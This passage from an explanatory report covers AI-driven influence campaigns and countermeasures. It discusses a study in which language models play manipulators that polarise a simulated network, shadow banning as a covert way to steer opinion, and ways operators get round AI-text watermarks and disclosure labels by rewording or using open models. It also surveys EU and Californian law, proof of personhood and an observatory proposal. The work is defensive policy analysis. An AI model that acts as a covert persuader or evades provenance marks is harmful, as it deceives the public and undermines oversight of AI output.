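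X began showing an account's country in late 2025. This could expose a foreign account that poses as a local one, but according to the University of Cambridge, many vendors sell ways around such labels. Country labels also do not help against domestic operators.

### Defences in a simulated network

Platforms could also try to make their users harder to manipulate. *Opinion Polarization in LLM-Based Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi, Shirzadi and Zehmakan, 2026) tested this with language models playing the users. Each user had an opinion between −1 and 1, a level of stubbornness and a tendency to post often or rarely. Up to six users became manipulators, who tried to push each side towards its own extreme. They posted as often as the simulation allowed and, in the main version, never changed their minds. Polarisation, measured as the variance of opinions, grew faster when there were more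 manipulators.

The researchers first tried reactive defences, in which chosen users act as moderators. Neutral moderators always argue for the middle, while contrarian moderators take the extreme opposite to the one most of their contacts lean towards. Contrarians generally worked better in highly polarised networks under attack, but without an attack they could make polarisation worse by introducing extreme opinions of their own. A platform would therefore need to be fairly sure a campaign was under way before using them.

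Proactive defences change the whole network and don't require the platform to identify anyone. The researchers tried five:

- showing users neutral posts from outside the network
- showing them random earlier posts
- linking them to people they didn't know
- giving each reader a 50 percent chance of missing any post by someone whose opinion was beyond 0.5 in either direction
- making everyone post more often

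Both kinds of defence reduced polarisation during an attack, but across ten runs of each experiment they generally did not bring it back to the level without manipulators. Making everyone more active had a notable effect, partly because it shrinks the manipulators' share of posts. In a network with six manipulators at an activity level of 1 and 94 ordinary users at 0.1, the manipulators write 6 ÷ 15.4, or 39 percent, of all posts. If everyone else rises to 0.3, that share falls to 6 ÷ 34.2, or 18 percent. A real platform can't make people post three times as often, but it could show more posts from those who rarely post.

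Proactive defences avoid false accusations, but they affect genuine users too. The filter for extreme posts would hide many sincere ones and miss an agent that argued moderately. The danger may also be smaller than the simulation suggests. The manipulators took over accounts that already had an audience, and without the filter every post reached all of that audience. The model playing the reader had to give a new opinion after each post, whereas real people can scroll past.

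### When hiding posts becomes manipulation

A platform that suspects an account can show its posts to fewer people without telling the owner. Users call this shadow banning. If the suspicion is wrong, this does less damage than suspension, but an owner who never finds out can't appeal.

A platform could also use shadow banning to steer opinion. Chen and Zaman (2024) developed a method for this in *Shaping opinions in social networks with shadow banning*. They assumed bounded confidence, meaning that people are influenced only by opinions within 0.1 of their own. The platform hides some or all of a user's posts from each follower whom those posts would not move in the desired direction.

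Suppose Ana's opinion is 0.46, Ben's is 0.54 and Carla's is 0.62. Ana and Ben follow each other, as do Ben and Carla. A platform that wants to raise the average hides Ana's posts from Ben and Ben's posts from Carla. Ben's posts still pull Ana's opinion up, and Carla's still pull Ben's up, so opinions can now only rise. The policy looks even-handed because it restricts one person below 0.5 and one above it.

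Chen and Zaman simulated a year in which a platform reduced the flow of posts on two networks of 30,000 Twitter users, one from the 2016 American election and one from the Gilets Jaunes protests. They capped the reduction at 5 percent, averaged over all links.

| Platform's aim | US election | Gilets Jaunes |
|---|---|---|
| Raise average opinion | 9% higher | 12% higher |
| Bring opinions together | Variance 7% lower | Variance 23% lower |
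| Drive opinions apart | Variance 40% higher | Variance 60% higher |

These changes are relative to the same network with no posts hidden. In the Gilets Jaunes network, the policy for raising support for the protesters began by restricting supporters at nearly three times the rate of opponents, so an auditor who counted restricted users would have suspected a bias against the protesters. Chen and Zaman therefore recommend checking which way the hidden posts would have shifted readers' opinions. This check requires records of who was shown which posts, which outside researchers rarely have.

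The calculation assumes that the platform can estimate everyone's opinion every day and that people follow the bounded-confidence rule. As with the other network models, nobody has shown that real opinions would move this much. But a platform already controls what everyone sees, which gives it a large practical advantage over an influence agent. The platform's main limitation is that hiding posts can't push anyone beyond the most extreme opinions already in the network, whereas a bot can introduce new ones.

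### Laws on disclosure and platform risk

Transparency rules in the European Union's AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), chatbots and other interactive systems must tell people that they are AI. AI-made images, audio and video must carry clear labels and marks that software can read. *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the rules bind both the companies that make AI and those that use it.

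Article 50, which contains these rules, also requires labels on some AI-written text about matters of public interest. The text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. An influencer who selects AI-written drafts and publishes them under a real name might therefore not have to label them.

AI companies must also make their models' text detectable. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Anthropic explained in August how it would mark text from Claude. One common method builds a statistical pattern into the choice of words. The pattern is hard to detect in a two-sentence post, and rewording can remove it. An operator can also use an open model that adds no mark.

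The Act covers a foreign operator whose AI output people in the EU use, but regulators can't fine someone they can't identify, and they may be unable to collect a fine from someone in Russia or Iran. More than 180 organisations have signed a voluntary code on how to comply, but a covert operator has no reason to sign it.

The Digital Services Act instead requires the largest platforms to assess at least once a year how their services could harm elections and public debate, including through fake accounts and automation, and to take reasonable steps to reduce the risk. They must also generally tell users whose posts they make less visible, which makes shadow banning harder to justify. The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly because anyone could buy the blue check mark, which misled users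 about whether accounts were genuine.

This law can affect a covert foreign operator indirectly, because a platform can remove an account without knowing who runs it. But it doesn't require platforms to catch every such account, and in 2025 Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues could still buy fake engagement cheaply on all seven platforms they tested. Removal rates had risen since 2024, but it is hard to credit the law with this because the highest rate was on a Russian network.

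California's bot disclosure law, in force since July 2019, is much narrower. As enacted, it forbids using an undisclosed bot to mislead people in California about its being artificial, but only if the aim is to deceive them about the content of a message and so influence a vote or a sale. A bot that argued honestly for a basic income outside an election would probably be legal even if it posed as a neighbour. The law defines a bot as an account whose actions are all or nearly all automated, so it may not cover accounts that a person and a program run together. It imposes no duty on platforms, and the state has little power over an anonymous operator abroad.

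### The argument against banning bots

A broad ban on automated posts would be simpler to write, but it would cover weather services, satire and reminders to vote. It would also restrict what people can say, because people write the bots or choose their instructions. Schroeder and colleagues note in their *Science* article on AI swarms that openly labelled AI tools could help people join public debate if they lack time or don't speak the language well.

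Compulsory disclosure is also a problem for people who post anonymously, because a critic accused of being a bot may have to reveal who they are to keep their account. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, made this objection to an early version of California's law that would have required platforms to respond to reports of undisclosed bots. Legislators removed that requirement before passing the law. American courts also protect anonymous political speech. In 1995 the Supreme Court struck down an Ohio ban on anonymous campaign leaflets.

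These arguments are strong against banning all bots but weaker against rules on deception, because a person can speak anonymously without pretending to be 50 unconnected people. Schroeder and colleagues recommend that platforms look for fake identities and hidden coordination rather than judge whether posts are true, so that nobody has to decide which political claims are acceptable. Platforms would still sometimes mistake activists for influence agents.

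### Proof of personhood and account fees

One proposal would require each user to prove that they are a real person, which would make it harder to run many accounts. A trusted body could check someone once and issue a digital credential. Cryptography would let the platform confirm that the credential was valid and belonged to only one person, without learning that person's name. An operator with 1,000 accounts would then need 1,000 people's credentials instead of a supply of phone numbers.

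Schroeder and colleagues consider this kind of measure among the most promising ways to make mass manipulation more expensive, but they list several objections. Millions of people online have no official identification, and checking faces or fingerprints creates privacy risks. Dissidents and whistleblowers could be in danger if anyone linked their credentials to their posts. Criminals can hijack verified accounts, so the researchers suggest verifying people again from time to time.

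Rented accounts are a harder problem, because someone who needs money could pass every check and then let an operator's software write the posts. A credential proves only that a person obtained the account, so it can't show whose opinions the account posts. Credentials would help most against campaigns that need hundreds of accounts, and least against one well-placed account like the agent in Hunter and Zaman's model.

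In October 2023 X began a trial in New Zealand and the Philippines that required new users to verify a phone number and pay $1 a year to post, like or reply. Radivojevic and colleagues thought the policy might reduce large bot networks but were unsure about its effect on individual bots. X had not published results when they wrote in 2024.

At that price, a network of 1,140 accounts like fox8 would pay $1,140 a year. This might make spam unprofitable for someone who earns less than a dollar per account, but a government could easily afford it. The fee would be a bigger obstacle for people who are poor or have no bank card, and a payment record could expose a dissident. Fees can also help an operator if paying brings extra visibility, as it does with X's blue check mark.

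### Cutting off money and models

Platforms could refuse to pay for posts that fake accounts have spread, and ignore fake engagement when they rank posts or share advertising revenue. Schroeder and colleagues also want them to publish independently audited figures on bot traffic. These measures would hurt cryptocurrency promoters and people who make money from outrage, but would do little against a state that funds propaganda from its own budget. Operators could also sabotage a rival's income by sending bots to like the rival's posts.

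Authorities could also pursue the vendors. Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit tried to trace ten cryptocurrency payments that Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues had made to vendors. It could reliably follow only four, because payment services had mixed the rest with other customers' money. One vendor, probably based in Russia, had received about $265,000 at a single address in 26 months. Vendors can easily create new addresses, so its total income may have been much higher.

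Platforms have mixed incentives to act against fake activity. It can inflate the figures they show advertisers, and some platforms also sell the tools that produce it. Indicator's *2025 the year tech embraced fakeness* points out that companies such as Meta and Google have invested billions in AI and also set and enforce the rules on how people use it on their services.

AI companies can ban customers who use their models for covert campaigns, sometimes before a post appears. Bans make campaigns less convenient to run, but a determined operator can still use a capable open model, which its developer can't withdraw once people have downloaded it. The New York Times has reported campaigns that used open models.

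### An AI Influence Observatory

Each platform sees only its own part of a campaign. Schroeder and colleagues propose an AI Influence Observatory, a network of universities, non-governmental organisations and international bodies that would combine evidence. It would set common standards, take reports from journalists and whistleblowers, and publish verified descriptions of incidents. It could not punish anyone, but national regulators could use its findings. A separate international body could investigate serious cases that cross borders.

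The observatory could help connect accounts on X with others on TikTok that no single company would link. But it would depend on data that platforms have been slow to share, and it would need to persuade people that it was impartial. Critics accused the election research partnership that DiResta helped run of censorship, even though it too published evidence and had no power to remove posts.

A government that could order platforms to remove "inauthentic" accounts might use that power against a protest movement. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that officials could enforce badly designed rules selectively. They suggest commercial penalties instead, such as removing non-compliant platforms from app stores or advertising markets. Those penalties would give a few large companies, including Apple and Google, even more power over where people can speak.

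Two of their other proposals depend heavily on accurate detection. One would have companies promptly disclose when they flag an account for coordinated deception. With the detector in the earlier example, this would mostly cast suspicion on genuine users. The other is an optional "AI shield" that labels suspicious posts and lets users hide them. If the shield learned from user reports, a swarm could report its opponents and vouch for its own accounts.

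Schroeder and colleagues also discuss defensive AI agents that would answer propaganda with clearly labelled posts, and call this perhaps the most dangerous option. A government could use such agents to promote itself, and too many of them would crowd out human voices. The researchers would allow them only under independent oversight and only in response to verified manipulation. Labelling a reply would identify its source but wouldn't make it persuasive, and nobody has shown that such replies undo whatever effect a campaign had.
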